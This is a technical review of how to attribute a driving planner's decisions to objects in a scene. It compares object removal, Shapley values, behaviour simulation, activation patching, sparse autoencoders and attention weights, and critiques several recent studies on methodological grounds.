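Stability under retraining may be worse. For a camera-based planner, an image editor would have to repaint almost all the traffic, and the result may look unlike anything in the training data. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, show that two models with the same outputs on all realistic inputs can still receive different attributions if the method tests them on unrealistic ones. A planner and its retrained copy could therefore agree on every ordinary street but disagree on an edited image that contains one car and a large area of generated road.

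An experimenter can also run both tests. For 14 objects, this takes 30 plans: one for the full scene, one for the empty road, 14 with one object missing and 14 with one object present. If an object scores high when added to the empty road but low when removed from the full scene, this suggests that something else in the scene can take its place. The reverse suggests that the object's effect depends on another object. Mueller recommends a similar combination for networks, switching off active components and also switching on inactive ones.

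### Removing pairs and groups

Neither test identifies the partner. To find it, the experimenter has to remove objects together. If $s_{ij}$ is the change in speed after removing objects $i$ and $j$ at once, then

$$I_{ij} = s_{ij} - s_i - s_j$$

measures how far the pair departs from two independent causes. For the oncoming cars it is $10 - 1 - 0 = 9$, for the slow cars it is $10 - 10 - 10 = -10$, and for a car and the parked van it is zero. A scene with 14 objects has 91 pairs, which is manageable, and 364 groups of three. The larger groups matter because a test of pairs would still miss three oncoming cars if each was enough to stop the turn.

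Pair scores are noisier than single-removal scores because $I_{ij}$ combines the average plans from four versions of the scene rather than two. They therefore need twice as many sampled paths for the same precision. With 91 pairs and a 5% false-alarm rate, four or five pairs that don't interact would appear to do so by chance. Testing only pairs of objects that could block the same manoeuvre would reduce both the computation and the number of false alarms.

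Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, removed groups of image regions from the inputs of three end-to-end planners, including UniAD. They divided the six camera images into small patches, merged neighbouring patches into groups, ranked the groups, and then ranked the patches within each group. To rate a set of regions $S$ out of all regions $V$, they used

$$F(S) = -\lambda_{\text{suf}}\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y}\rVert_2 + \lambda_{\text{nec}}\lVert \hat{y}(V\setminus S) - \hat{y}\rVert_2$$

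Here $\hat{y}$ is the original path, $\hat{y}(S)$ is the path when the planner receives only the regions in $S$, and the two $\lambda$ are weights. The first term measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity. The search repeatedly adds the group that raises $F$ the most and uses the increase as that group's score.

With both weights set to 1, the formula gives the two oncoming cars increases of 11 for car 1 and 9 for car 2. These are exactly twice the Shapley values, but this relationship is guaranteed only for two objects. With more objects, the increases depend on the order in which the search picks them, so when two objects nearly tie for first, the choice between them can change the scores of objects picked later.

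The search took an average of 174 seconds per scene for the fastest of the three planners and 1,270 seconds for UniAD. A full search without the grouping step took four to five times as long. The patches don't correspond to whole objects. Yang and colleagues also fill the removed areas with a fixed baseline value, so their scores include any effect the fill has on the planner.

### Dividing the credit

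For an investigator who wants to divide the whole response among the objects, the Shapley value is the natural choice. Let $v(S)$ be the braking when only the objects in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all $n$ objects. The Shapley value of object $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what object $i$ adds to the set $S$, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the objects in $S$ come before $i$. In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) apply the same formula to the features of an investment strategy. They value it because the scores add up to the full difference from the baseline and because two features with the same effect get the same score. Adding the features in one fixed order also gives the right total,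 but the first of two interchangeable features gets all the credit and the second gets none.

A Shapley value does not predict the effect of removing a single object from the full scene. Oncoming car 2 has a value of 4.5 m/s, yet removing it changes nothing. *Null importance* (2026) draws the general distinction between a feature's effect when it is missing from the full model and its average contribution to all possible subsets.

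The exact calculation requires a plan for every subset of objects, or $2^n$ plans. For 14 objects, that is 16,384 versions of one scene, more than five times the number of edited images in Counter-nuScenes. Most programs therefore sample the orders at random, so the scores vary with the sample, as they do in SHAP. In a single random order, car 1 scores either 10 higher or 8 lower than car 2, depending on which car comes first. The average gap is only 1, so a program would need about 220 random orders to rank the cars correctly in 95% of runs. With 14 objects, that is about 3,000 plans, compared with 15 for simple removal. Pairing each sampled order with its reverse would eliminate the error in this example, because each car would then come first equally often.

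Lin and colleagues derive two limits on how far a list of scores can move when the model changes. The first applies when no output changes by more than $\epsilon$ for any subset of objects. The list then moves by at most $2\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$ in straight-line distance, for both removal scores and Shapley values. When the two planners swap weights, their outputs differ by at most 1 m/s, so the limit is 2.83 m/s. Both lists move by 1.41 m/s.

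The second limit uses the combined change over all subsets and is lower for Shapley values. Its multiplier is $\sqrt{2/n}$ for them and $\sqrt{n+1}$ for removal, or 0.38 and 3.9 with 14 objects. Much of this advantage comes from averaging over thousands of plans. If every plan has independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an exact Shapley value for one of 14 objects, which uses 16,384 plans, has an error of about $0.15\sigma$, and a removal score has an error of $1.41\sigma$. Spreading the same number of plans across the 15 scenes needed for removal would reduce the removal error to about $0.04\sigma$. Shapley values are therefore worth computing when the question is how to divide credit among the objects, but they are an inefficient way to reduce noise.

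### PixelSHAP on driving scenes

PixelSHAP, the method behind the comparison of masking shapes, applies Shapley values to objects in photographs. The models it explains produce text rather than a path, so Goldshmidt defines $v(S)$ as the similarity in meaning between the model's original answer and its answer when it sees only the objects in $S$. PixelSHAP first masks each object separately and then tries a few combinations. This requires only slightly more model runs than there are objects and takes about 15 to 74 seconds per image, depending on the model.

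With so few combinations, the result may be close to single-object removal. Goldshmidt argues that covering objects one at a time already has a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values, a figure from earlier work on text prompts. An average like this can hide failures in scenes with redundant objects. In the example with two oncoming cars and a van, the removal scores are 1, 0 and 2, the Shapley values are 5.5, 4.5 and 2, and the correlation between the two sets is −0.69.

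Goldshmidt motivates the method with a driving example in which a model generates the sentence that a pedestrian is crossing the street, and the picture shows several pedestrians. The aim is to identify which one the sentence refers to. But if two are crossing, covering either one leaves the sentence true, and both may score close to zero. Exact Shapley values would divide the credit fairly between them but wouldn't single out one pedestrian either.

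The paper's only direct evidence on driving is an illustration in which GPT-4o describes a car crash and the important objects are highlighted. All its measurements come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. With the best mask, PixelSHAP ranked the right object among the top three in 88% of images for GPT-4o and 89% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each question had exactly one right object, so the test can't measure how PixelSHAP handles objects that can stand in for one another.

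### Changing what other drivers do

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep all the vehicles and vary their behaviour, which is a less drastic change than deleting a car. Their method, CEMA, takes a recorded drive back to a moment before the decision, simulates 100 plausible ways the traffic could have continued, and records whether the self-driving car makes the manoeuvre in question in each. A logistic regression, a simple model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then predicts the manoeuvre from facts about the other vehicles, such as whether one was slowing down. The regression's weights are the scores, and they show which behaviour of other drivers goes together with the decision across the simulations.

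Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on IGP2, a planner that searches through possible manoeuvres and is not an end-to-end model. In one scenario, CEMA attributed the planner's lane change to the car ahead, which was slowing down to turn right. The causes CEMA identified matched expert explanations in all four scenarios. Those explanations came from the paper that introduced IGP2, which shares an author with the CEMA study. The main causes in the first scenario remained the same with 20 vehicles and 180 possible features. The 200 survey participants rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other people, but they judged how good the explanations seemed, not whether they matched the planner.

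CEMA can in principle detect both oncoming cars, because one of them turns off in some simulations. How strongly it detects them depends on the traffic forecast. Suppose each car independently keeps coming in a share $p$ of the simulations. The self-driving car always waits when car 1 comes. When car 1 doesn't come, the self-driving car waits only if car 2 comes, which happens in a share $p$ of those simulations. Car 1 therefore changes how often the self-driving car waits by $1 - p$, which is 0.5 if $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.1 if $p$ is 0.9. In the second case, only about ten of the 100 simulations are without car 1, so the sampling error is roughly as large as the difference.

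Gyevnar and colleagues checked stability by repeating the calculation 50 times for each sample size, from 5 to 100 simulations. The correct causes ranked highest even in small samples, and making the traffic forecast less accurate barely changed the weights. But their scenarios had fairly clear main causes, so the test doesn't cover a case like the left turn with a confident forecast. For a camera-based planner, a simulator would also have to render the images for all 100 drives, and the planner would have to respond to them frame by frame.

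## How a removal spreads through the scene representation

Two objects can hide each other's influence even in a network that represents them separately, and driving networks mix their representations. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes end-to-end models as coupling perception, prediction and planning in one shared representation. This scene representation is the set of internal numbers the model uses to encode the road, the objects and their relations. The numbers that describe a pedestrian also contain information about the kerb and nearby cars, and some information about the pedestrian is in numbers that mainly describe other things. Researchers call such a representation entangled. An object's effect then has no single location in the network, and its removal score depends on where an engineer deletes the object.

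### How information about objects mixes

Many camera-based planners first process the images with convolutions, which compute each cell of a new feature map from a small neighbourhood of cells in the previous map. With 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, a cell depends on a square of 21 by 21 cells after ten layers, and the square grows faster if the network shrinks the map along the way. *CROCODILE* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect by cropping an object in two ways. Cropping a car from the photograph and processing only the crop produces features that describe little besides the car. Processing the whole photograph and then cutting the car's area out of the feature map produces features that also describe the surroundings.

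Attention mixes information over any distance, so a single transformer layer can put information about a pedestrian on the left into the vector for a van on the right.

Converting images to a bird's-eye-view grid spreads objects further, because a camera image doesn't directly show distance. Li and colleagues' planner estimates the probability of each depth for every pixel and scatters the pixel's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. If the network gives a car a 60% chance of being 20 m away and a 40% chance of being 25 m away, 40% of the car's features end up 5 m behind its more likely position. Later blocks average each feature over the entire grid and use the averages to rescale that feature in every cell. Removing a bus from the image can therefore change values across the grid, including in cells that describe empty road.

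### Deleting a vector after the mixing

Suppose a planner stores one number for a pedestrian and one for a braking car, and slows down by their sum. The numbers are initially 8 m/s for the pedestrian and 2 m/s for the car. An attention layer then replaces both numbers with their average, so each becomes 5 m/s and the sum stays at 10 m/s.

If an image editor removes the pedestrian, the attention layer has only the car to average over, and the planner slows by 2 m/s. The pedestrian's removal score is therefore 8, and by the same reasoning the car's is 2. If an engineer instead zeroes either object's number after the attention layer, both objects score 5. If each object's number after attention is 60% the other object's value and 40% its own, the same zeroing gives the pedestrian 4.4 and the car 5.6, which reverses the ranking.

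Late zeroing mismeasures the pedestrian's total influence here because it leaves the pedestrian's contribution to the car's number in place and deletes the car's contribution to the pedestrian's number. It does correctly measure how much the later layers use the pedestrian's number.

Guo and colleagues used late zeroing on SparseDrive, which did not undo any mixing before the final planning stage. That stage takes only the 50 detections with the highest confidence. A zeroed vector keeps its place among them, whereas removing the object from the images would let another detection take that place.

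A late deletion misses more when other parts of the network carry the same information. Zeroing the obstacle list hardly affected Li and colleagues' planner, but zeroing the traffic-light input cut its driving score from 95.30 to 49.74. The bird's-eye-view grid apparently makes up for the missing obstacle list but not for the missing traffic-light input.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted value. Zeroing the planned route lowered the score to 20.64, which suggests that the planner depends heavily on the route. Yet when Li and colleagues substituted a different route, the car's behaviour barely changed unless they also moved the target point. By changing both, they could steer the car the wrong way down a road. Someone who edited only the route might have concluded that it was unimportant.

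Li and colleagues also masked random parts of the bird's-eye-view features during driving. The car then hit obstacles and ran red lights more often, even though the planner still received the obstacles and the colour of the light as separate inputs. The paper gives no figures for this test, and random masks can't isolate one object. But the result suggests that the planner needs the bird's-eye-view features to use the other inputs, for example to work out where to stop for a light.

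### Following a removal through Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues examined how far the effects of a removal spread inside Alpamayo 1. The model consists of a vision encoder with 27 blocks, a language model with 36 layers, and a trajectory decoder with 36 layers. The vision encoder turns each camera image into 180 vectors, or tokens, each covering one patch of the image. The language model processes these tokens as part of a sequence of 3,006.

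For each pair of original and edited images, Panda and colleagues compared the network's internal vectors at the same place in both runs. If $\mathbf{h}$ is a vector from the original run and $\mathbf{h}'$ its counterpart from the edited run, the cosine difference is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}'}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}'\rVert}$$

It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For small angles it equals about half the squared angle (in radians), so it makes small changes look smaller. The last column of the table gives the corresponding angle.

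| Place in the network | Cosine difference | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, at the object | about −0.0000001 for every class | none |
| Language model, layers 0 to 15 | flat for every class | – |
| Language model, layer 35, at a removed bus | about 0.06 | 20° |
| Language model, layer 35, at a removed truck | about 0.02 | 11° |
| Language model, at a removed car or bicycle | near 0 throughout | – |
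| Last token before the trajectory decoder | 0.0002 (median) | 1.1° |

The result for the vision encoder is probably a measurement error. A cosine difference can't be negative, and values around one ten-millionth are the size of rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. Rounding explains the negative sign better than Panda and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the repainted area is more consistent than the original. Replacing a car with empty road should also change the vectors for that part of the picture. The language model receives the image only through the vision encoder, so the later differences must have passed through it. The comparison may have used the wrong patches, or a few large components may have dominated the vectors and masked changes in the rest.

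In the language model, the classes separate from layer 15 onwards. The model could be starting to process buses differently from cars in its middle layers, but the classes also differ in size, which could also explain the separation. If the 180 tokens cover the whole nuScenes picture of 1,600 by 900 pixels, each one covers 8,000 pixels. Objects below fifth place in the removal rankings average fewer than 5,000 pixels, less than one token, so the tokens at a small object mostly represent its surroundings. A bus can fill several tokens. Comparing buses with cars of the same size in the picture would separate the effect of class from that of size.

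For most classes, the change stayed close to the removed object's tokens. Buses were the only class for which the average change over all image tokens clearly exceeded the change at the object. Panda and colleagues suggest that the model reinterprets the surroundings when a large vehicle disappears, but the image editor also has to invent more of the street in that case. Taken at face value, the results give only limited support to their view that the model processes the scene as a whole, because the change stayed local for most classes.

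The last token before the trajectory decoder changed most in layers 20 to 25, after which the cosine difference shrank to a median of 0.0002. Panda and colleagues conclude that most removals barely affect what is passed to the decoder. However, a small cosine difference can hide a large change in content if the vectors share a big component. If the part that varies between scenes were only 2% as long as the part that stays the same, two unrelated streets would differ by about 0.0004, and a difference of 0.0002 would be substantial. Panda and colleagues give no value for unrelated streets. The difference might also shrink because the final layers of a language model prepare the next token, which may be the same in both runs.

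The trajectory decoder then enlarged the difference in every case. Depending on the class, the mean factor was between 115 and 180, and the median was between 47 and 106. Panda and colleagues don't define this factor exactly, but if it is a ratio of two cosine differences, the median angle grew only about 7 to 10 times. Such a ratio also becomes very large when the handoff difference is close to zero, which probably explains why the means are so far above the medians.

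Panda and colleagues describe the decoder as a sensitive amplifier, but the decoder starts from random numbers. If those numbers differed between the original and edited runs, its internal vectors would differ even for identical images. Dividing that difference by a tiny change at the handoff would always give a large ratio, which would look like strong amplification.

### Four patterns and one free number

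Panda and colleagues sorted the removals into four patterns, based on whether the change at the handoff and the change in the model's accuracy were each above or below its median. They measured accuracy by minADE, the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the model's sampled paths. The last column shows what the shares would be if the two changes were unrelated.

| Pattern | Change at handoff | Change in minADE | Share | If unrelated |
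|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Large | Large | 33.0% | 25% |
| Transparent | Small | Small | 33.1% | 25% |
| Decoupled | Large | Small | 16.9% | 25% |
| Silent | Small | Large | 16.9% | 25% |

The matching pairs of shares are a result of the method. By definition, half the removals lie above each median. Coupled and decoupled removals must therefore add up to 50%, and so must coupled and silent ones, which makes the decoupled and silent shares equal. Once the coupled share is known, the other three follow from it. With a coupled share $c$, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers is

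$$4c - 1 = 4 \times 0.33 - 1 = 0.32$$

This association is moderate and, with about 3,000 removals, very unlikely to be due to chance. If both quantities follow normal distributions, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 between the underlying values. Part of it could come from differences between scenes. At a busy junction, for instance, both the handoff and the sampled paths may vary more, whichever object is removed.

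Splitting any two loosely related quantities at their medians would produce four such groups, so the groups are not evidence of four distinct mechanisms, even though names such as "silent" suggest them. The differences between object classes are more informative, though some rest on few cases. Buses were coupled in 62.9% of cases and motorcycles in 66.7%, but the data contain fewer than 15 motorcycles. Cars were transparent in 36.2% of cases, only slightly above the overall 33.1%.

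Using minADE also makes the patterns harder to interpret. If a removal moves the path from 1 m left of the recorded path to 1 m right of it, minADE stays the same, and the removal counts as having a small effect on the output. The average deviation (AD) would be 2 m. Panda and colleagues already have the AD for each removal, so they could repeat the classification with it.

The silent removals matter most for explanation because they appear to change the output without affecting the handoff. Panda and colleagues conclude that these objects influence the path by a route that bypasses the last token, which is plausible because the trajectory decoder in some models of this type can read the stored vectors of all the tokens. Sampling noise would also produce silent cases, since one lucky draw can change minADE even when nothing is removed. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, the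 observed shares would also arise if the handoff change fully determined the true effect and noise made up about three quarters of the variance in the output measure.

Running each unedited image twice with different sampling seeds would distinguish between the two explanations. If the reasoning text is the same in both runs, the handoff shouldn't change, so any large change in minADE would be a false silent case. If false silent cases are about as common as silent removals, noise is enough to explain the removals. If they are much rarer, the next step is to find the route. Panda and colleagues ran the unedited images with three seeds, but they don't report how much the handoff or minADE changed between runs.

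### Copying internal vectors from one run to another

Comparing two runs shows which vectors changed, but not which of the changes moved the path. Activation patching can test this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes it for a clean and a corrupted input. The experimenter stores the network's internal vectors from both runs, repeats the corrupted run with one vector replaced by its clean counterpart, and measures how the output changes. If the corrupted run gives the output $y$, and the repeated run with the replacement at layer $\ell$ gives $y_\ell$, the effect of the restored vector is

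$$E_\ell = y_\ell - y$$

For object removal, the original image would be the clean input and the edited image the corrupted input. Suppose a car plans to travel 10 m with a pedestrian in view and 21 m without. The experimenter runs the model on the edited image but copies in the pedestrian's tokens from the original run at layer 20. If the plan shrinks from 21 m to 17 m, restoring these tokens recovers 4 m of the 11 m difference. The rest must depend on other tokens at that layer, or on a combination of them.

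For the silent removals, the test would first copy only the last token. If the path returns to the original, the effect passed through the handoff, even if the cosine difference was small. If the path doesn't move, the experimenter can copy the image tokens next. Both runs need the same starting numbers and reasoning text, because sampling noise could otherwise change the path too.

Each measurement takes a full run of the model. Testing each of an image's 180 tokens separately at all 36 language-model layers would take 6,480 runs per removed object, not counting repeated sampling. Copying three groups of tokens at each layer instead (the object's tokens, the other image tokens and the last token) would take 108 runs.

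### Breaking the representation into features

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) combined patching with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry, or feature, has one recognisable meaning, such as "car ahead". They inserted autoencoders into two planners, GTRS and iPad, just before the stage that scores candidate paths. GTRS has separate outputs for several aspects of driving, such as progress, lane keeping and obeying traffic lights.

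To find out which features affect which outputs, Motzkus and Bernhard estimated every feature's influence from gradients, then replaced the strongest candidates with their average values, one at a time, and measured how each output changed. Several features responded to a car ahead, varying with its distance, type and colour. Together they influenced all the outputs, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the planner has learned to associate a stopped car with a red light. If so, removing the car from the picture could change how the planner assesses a light that is still there.

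The strength of this evidence depends on how links were selected. A link was kept if it exceeded a set fraction of the strongest link to the same output. If that strongest link was chosen only from the car-ahead features, every output was certain to keep at least one link from them, even if its influence was tiny.

The autoencoder also alters the planner it is meant to explain. In tests of one autoencoder type on GTRS, versions of different sizes reproduced between 96.5% and 99.5% of the variation in the internal vectors, but the planner's driving score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. The version with the lowest score reproduced 98% of the variation. An explanation in terms of features therefore depends on the choice of autoencoder as well as the planner.

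*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that mixes scene information completely. The planner takes one front-camera image, and all the information it uses to plan passes through a single vector of 384 numbers. This vector initially contains the car's past motion and intended direction, and the planner then adds information from the image in four steps. Individual objects therefore have no separate vectors that could be deleted.

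They ran the planner on 9,000 images, combining each with three intended directions and two motion histories, and measured how much each input contributed to the variance of the sparse features. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance, and combinations of the image with the direction or the motion history accounted for another 18.5%. More than half of the image's contribution therefore depended on where the car was going or how it had been moving. The same pedestrian can affect the features differently when the car is turning left than when it is going straight. The shares depend on which directions and histories the test includes, and some combinations, such as a left turn where the road has none, would be unrealistic.

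Gagvani and colleagues also compared two ways of linking features to braking. They edited images by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Then they increased those features directly and measured whether the planner braked harder. The two results had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and their correlation was 0.172. This correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation, although they describe the alignment as consistently positive. A feature's response to an added pedestrian is therefore a poor guide to whether that feature makes the planner brake. They acknowledge that flaws in the edited images could have lowered the agreement. Effects that need several features to change together would also lower it.

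### Whether object-centred designs make attribution more stable

A planner that represents each road user separately seems to avoid much of this problem. In PlanT, for example, deleting a vehicle's row removes the vehicle before any mixing, so it doesn't affect any later layer. The street also doesn't have to be repainted, which avoids adding noise.

These advantages help with measurement, but PlanT's attention layers still mix the rows after the input stage, just as they would mix image tokens. Models from two training runs can still rely on different vehicles, and one vehicle can still substitute for another. SparseDrive's separate vectors come after much of the image processing, so deletion is easier but still incomplete.

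Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the mixing itself. They gave an image network extra training before it learned to drive, so that the features in an object's area of the full picture would resemble the features of the object alone. With $S^+$ as the cosine similarity between these two and $S^-$ as the similarity between the lone object and a shifted area next to it, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 2 + S^- - S^+$$

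The study used the largest object in each picture, on the assumption that it is usually the closest and most important. The models predicted whether accelerating, steering left and steering right were possible, but didn't plan a path.

As the extra training went on, the share of attribution on objects rose and prediction accuracy fell. Five licensed drivers rated how convincing the explanations were, giving an average of 3.44 out of 5 with the extra training and 2.48 without it. But Zhang and colleagues trained the rated models only once, and for most of their other results they averaged five training runs without reporting how well the runs agreed. A higher share of attribution on objects is not evidence of stability, because two runs could have the same share while one favours the pedestrian and the other the parked van.

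Spieker and colleagues' tree models, which considered one object at a time, agreed with each other better than the graph networks did. This hints that less mixing might help, but trees and neural networks differ in many other ways, and neural networks were also less stable on ordinary tables, which have no objects to mix.

A fairer test could use PlanT and PlanCNN, which receive the same information about the traffic, PlanT as a list and PlanCNN as a grid. An experimenter would train several copies of each with different training seeds, delete the same vehicles from the simulator's records before building either input, and compare the copies' rankings within each design. If the copies of PlanT agreed with each other better than the copies of PlanCNN did, by more than their noise floors could explain, the object-centred design would have made the attribution itself more stable. If the two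 sets of copies agreed equally well, the design would only have made attribution easier and cleaner to measure. None of the driving studies discussed here makes this comparison.

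## Whether attention and saliency agree with object removal

Ranking $n$ objects by removal requires running the planner $n + 1$ times, or many more if it samples its paths at random. Attention weights require no extra computation because a transformer already computes them while planning. Gradient methods are also fast, since one backward pass through the network scores every pixel of a camera image. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez mention that a car could focus its detection and tracking on the objects most likely to influence its driving, which would need this speed. Using attention or gradients for this only works if they identify the same objects as removal does.

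### From attention weights to object scores

PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each. A head is a separate attention calculation, so one run produces 64 tables of weights. Each output of the model has a row in every table, which contains the weight it gives to each input and adds up to 1. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared three ways of combining these tables:

- *Last* averages the eight heads of the final layer and ignores the other layers.
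- *Sum* adds up the weights from all 64 tables. Renz and colleagues used this method on the original PlanT.
- *Rollout* averages the heads within each layer and multiplies the layers together, which also captures indirect influence. If an output gives a van a weight of 0.8, and the van's vector gave a pedestrian 0.5 one layer earlier, this route adds $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ to the pedestrian's score. Before multiplying, the method adds 1 to each vector's weight on itself, because part of every vector skips the attention layer.

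With $A_{y,o}$ as the combined weight that output $y$ gives to object $o$, the object's attention score is

$$A_o = \sum_{y\in\{3,4\}} A_{y,o} + \sum_{y\in\mathcal{P}} A_{y,o}$$

The first sum covers the third and fourth waypoints, which determine the planned speed. The second covers the 20 path points in $\mathcal{P}$, which determine the steering. Because every row has the same total, the path points can contribute ten times as much as the two waypoints, so an object that matters only for speed could score lower than it should.

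Attention can also differ from removal for a more basic reason. In a single layer, the output is an average of what the inputs contribute, weighted by attention. Suppose object $o$ has the weight $w_o$ and contributes $v_o$, and the other inputs contribute $m$ on average. Deleting the object then changes the output by

$$w_o\,\lvert v_o - m\rvert$$

Suppose the layer's output is the planned speed. A car ahead with a weight $w_o$ of 0.6 has no effect on the speed if its value $v_o$ and the value $m$ for the rest of the scene are both 10 m/s. Another car with a weight of 0.2 lowers the speed by 2 m/s if $v_o$ is 0 m/s and $m$ is 10 m/s. The attention score includes $w_o$ but not the difference between $v_o$ and $m$.

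### Attention and removal on PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez took their scenes from two CARLA maps, with the SUMO simulator controlling the surrounding traffic. For each removed object, they measured the change in planned speed, $\Delta v_o$, and the average distance between the two planned paths, $\mathrm{ADE}_o$. They divided both by their noise floors, the 99th percentiles of the changes caused by shuffling the object list, and kept the larger result:

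$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

An object is relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. A slow car ahead that lowers the planned speed by 3 m/s without moving the path has a relevance of 1.5. An object that changes the speed by 1.9 m/s and the path by 1.4 m has a relevance of 0.95, so it counts as irrelevant although it affects both.

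To decide which objects attention marks as relevant, they sorted the objects by attention score, divided each score by the next one down, and looked for the first ratio above a threshold $\beta$. The rule flags every object above that drop. With scores of 30, 29, 12 and 11 and a threshold of 2, for example, it flags the top two objects, because 29/12 is the first ratio above 2.

Recall is the share of relevant objects that the rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are relevant. The table gives the highest recall for Sum, at a threshold of $\beta = 1.1$, and its highest precision, at $\beta = 2.0$.

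| Measure | Straight road, one lane | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | – | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

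The recall and precision shown come from different settings, because raising one lowers the other. Last had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. Rollout had higher precision than Sum but lower recall.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute much of this to attention's tendency to flag the car directly ahead. PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front, so it may have learned to attend to that vehicle. Flagging the car ahead works on a single-lane road, where no scene had more than one relevant object. In one intersection scene, attention flagged a car ahead that was leaving the junction and missed another that was crossing the self-driving car's path.

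The recall of about 48% with two relevant objects may reflect the flagging rule more than attention. At $\beta = 1.1$, the rule stops at the first drop of more than 10%. If the top two scores differ by more than that, it flags only one object, and recall can't exceed 50%. We would see a recall of about 48% if the top object was nearly always relevant and the rule usually stopped there. Checking whether the two relevant objects have the two highest attention scores would be a fairer test of the ranking.

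The low precision on straight roads is also ambiguous, because precision apparently includes scenes without a relevant object, which recall leaves out. Any object flagged in such a scene is a false alarm. If only 30% of the single-lane straight scenes had a relevant object, a method that flagged one object in every scene, and always the right one when there was one, would have a precision of 30%. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't report how many of these scenes had a relevant object. The 27.9% precision therefore shows that attention often flags an object when none is relevant, but not that it usually picks the wrong object when one is.

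They also found that removal separates relevant from irrelevant objects much more sharply than attention does. They divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant objects in the scene, and at the 95th percentile the ratio was about ten times larger for removal than for attention. The comparison covers only scenes where all three attention methods had found every relevant object. But the ratio depends on the scale of the scores, so squaring every attention score would increase it without changing the ranking.

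### How reliable the reference is

The removal results used as the reference also have limits. The planned speed comes from the distance between two waypoints, 0.75 and 1 second ahead, so a noise floor of 2.0 m/s corresponds to a change of half a metre in that distance. If an object makes the car brake more than a second ahead, the planned speed doesn't reflect it. The noise floor for the path is 1.5 m, nearly half the width of a typical lane, so an object that shifts the path by a metre counts as irrelevant. Some of attention's false alarms may therefore be objects with a real but modest influence, and others may be redundant causes, which removing one object at a time misses.

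The opposite error, counting an object without influence as relevant, seems rare. For each noise floor, 1% of the changes caused by shuffling exceed it, so up to 2% of objects without influence could be counted as relevant by chance. But none of the single-lane straight scenes had two relevant objects, and some would have if this error were common.

Averaging each plan over several random orders of the object list would allow a lower threshold, because 16 orders would shrink the random part of the change to about a quarter of its size. If attention's precision then rose sharply, many of its false alarms would be objects that influence the plan weakly. Shuffling should change the attention scores too, but Lusvarghi and Gozalvez report a noise floor only for the plans.

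### Why the original PlanT test looked better for attention

In 2022, Renz and colleagues got a much more favourable result for attention. They took a rule-based driver that brakes for one vehicle at a time and let it see only the vehicle that PlanT ranked first. It kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it saw only the nearest vehicle.

This result is compatible with the later one because the test hardly penalises false alarms. If no vehicle matters, showing the driver an irrelevant one does no harm. The driver also needs to see only one vehicle at a time, and in scenes with one relevant object Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found recall of 85% to 98%. A miss in one frame may not matter either, since the driver gets a new choice in the next.

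The test measures how a vehicle affects the rule-based driver rather than how it affects PlanT. If PlanT gave a crossing car the highest attention but planned the same path with or without it, the rule-based driver would still see the car and brake, so the test would count this as a success. Renz and colleagues did find some failures, such as scenes where PlanT gave the highest attention to a car close behind instead of the relevant vehicle.

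### Known flaws as a test for explanations

We can judge explanations more directly when we already know something about what the planner responds to. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for such responses by moving, turning and removing parts of simulated scenes.

At roadworks, the model steered around the obstacle because of the traffic cones and ignored the warning sign. With the cones removed and the sign still there, it no longer steered around the obstacle. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the model still swerved as if they were in its own lane. An explanation that named the roadworks as the cause would look sensible in both cases and hide the fault. Removing one cone at a time could also miss the model's dependence on cones if the remaining ones still triggered the swerve.

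The model also used the car's own angle as a sign that the road was clear. In four scenes where oncoming traffic blocked overtaking, turning the car by 10 to 15 degrees made the planned speed jump to normal driving speed. The rule-based driver in the training data pulls out only when the way is free, so in those recordings a turned car always had a clear road. Removing an oncoming car should change little there, so a low removal score would be correct. But neither attention nor removal could reveal the cause, because the car's own angle is not one of the objects they rank.

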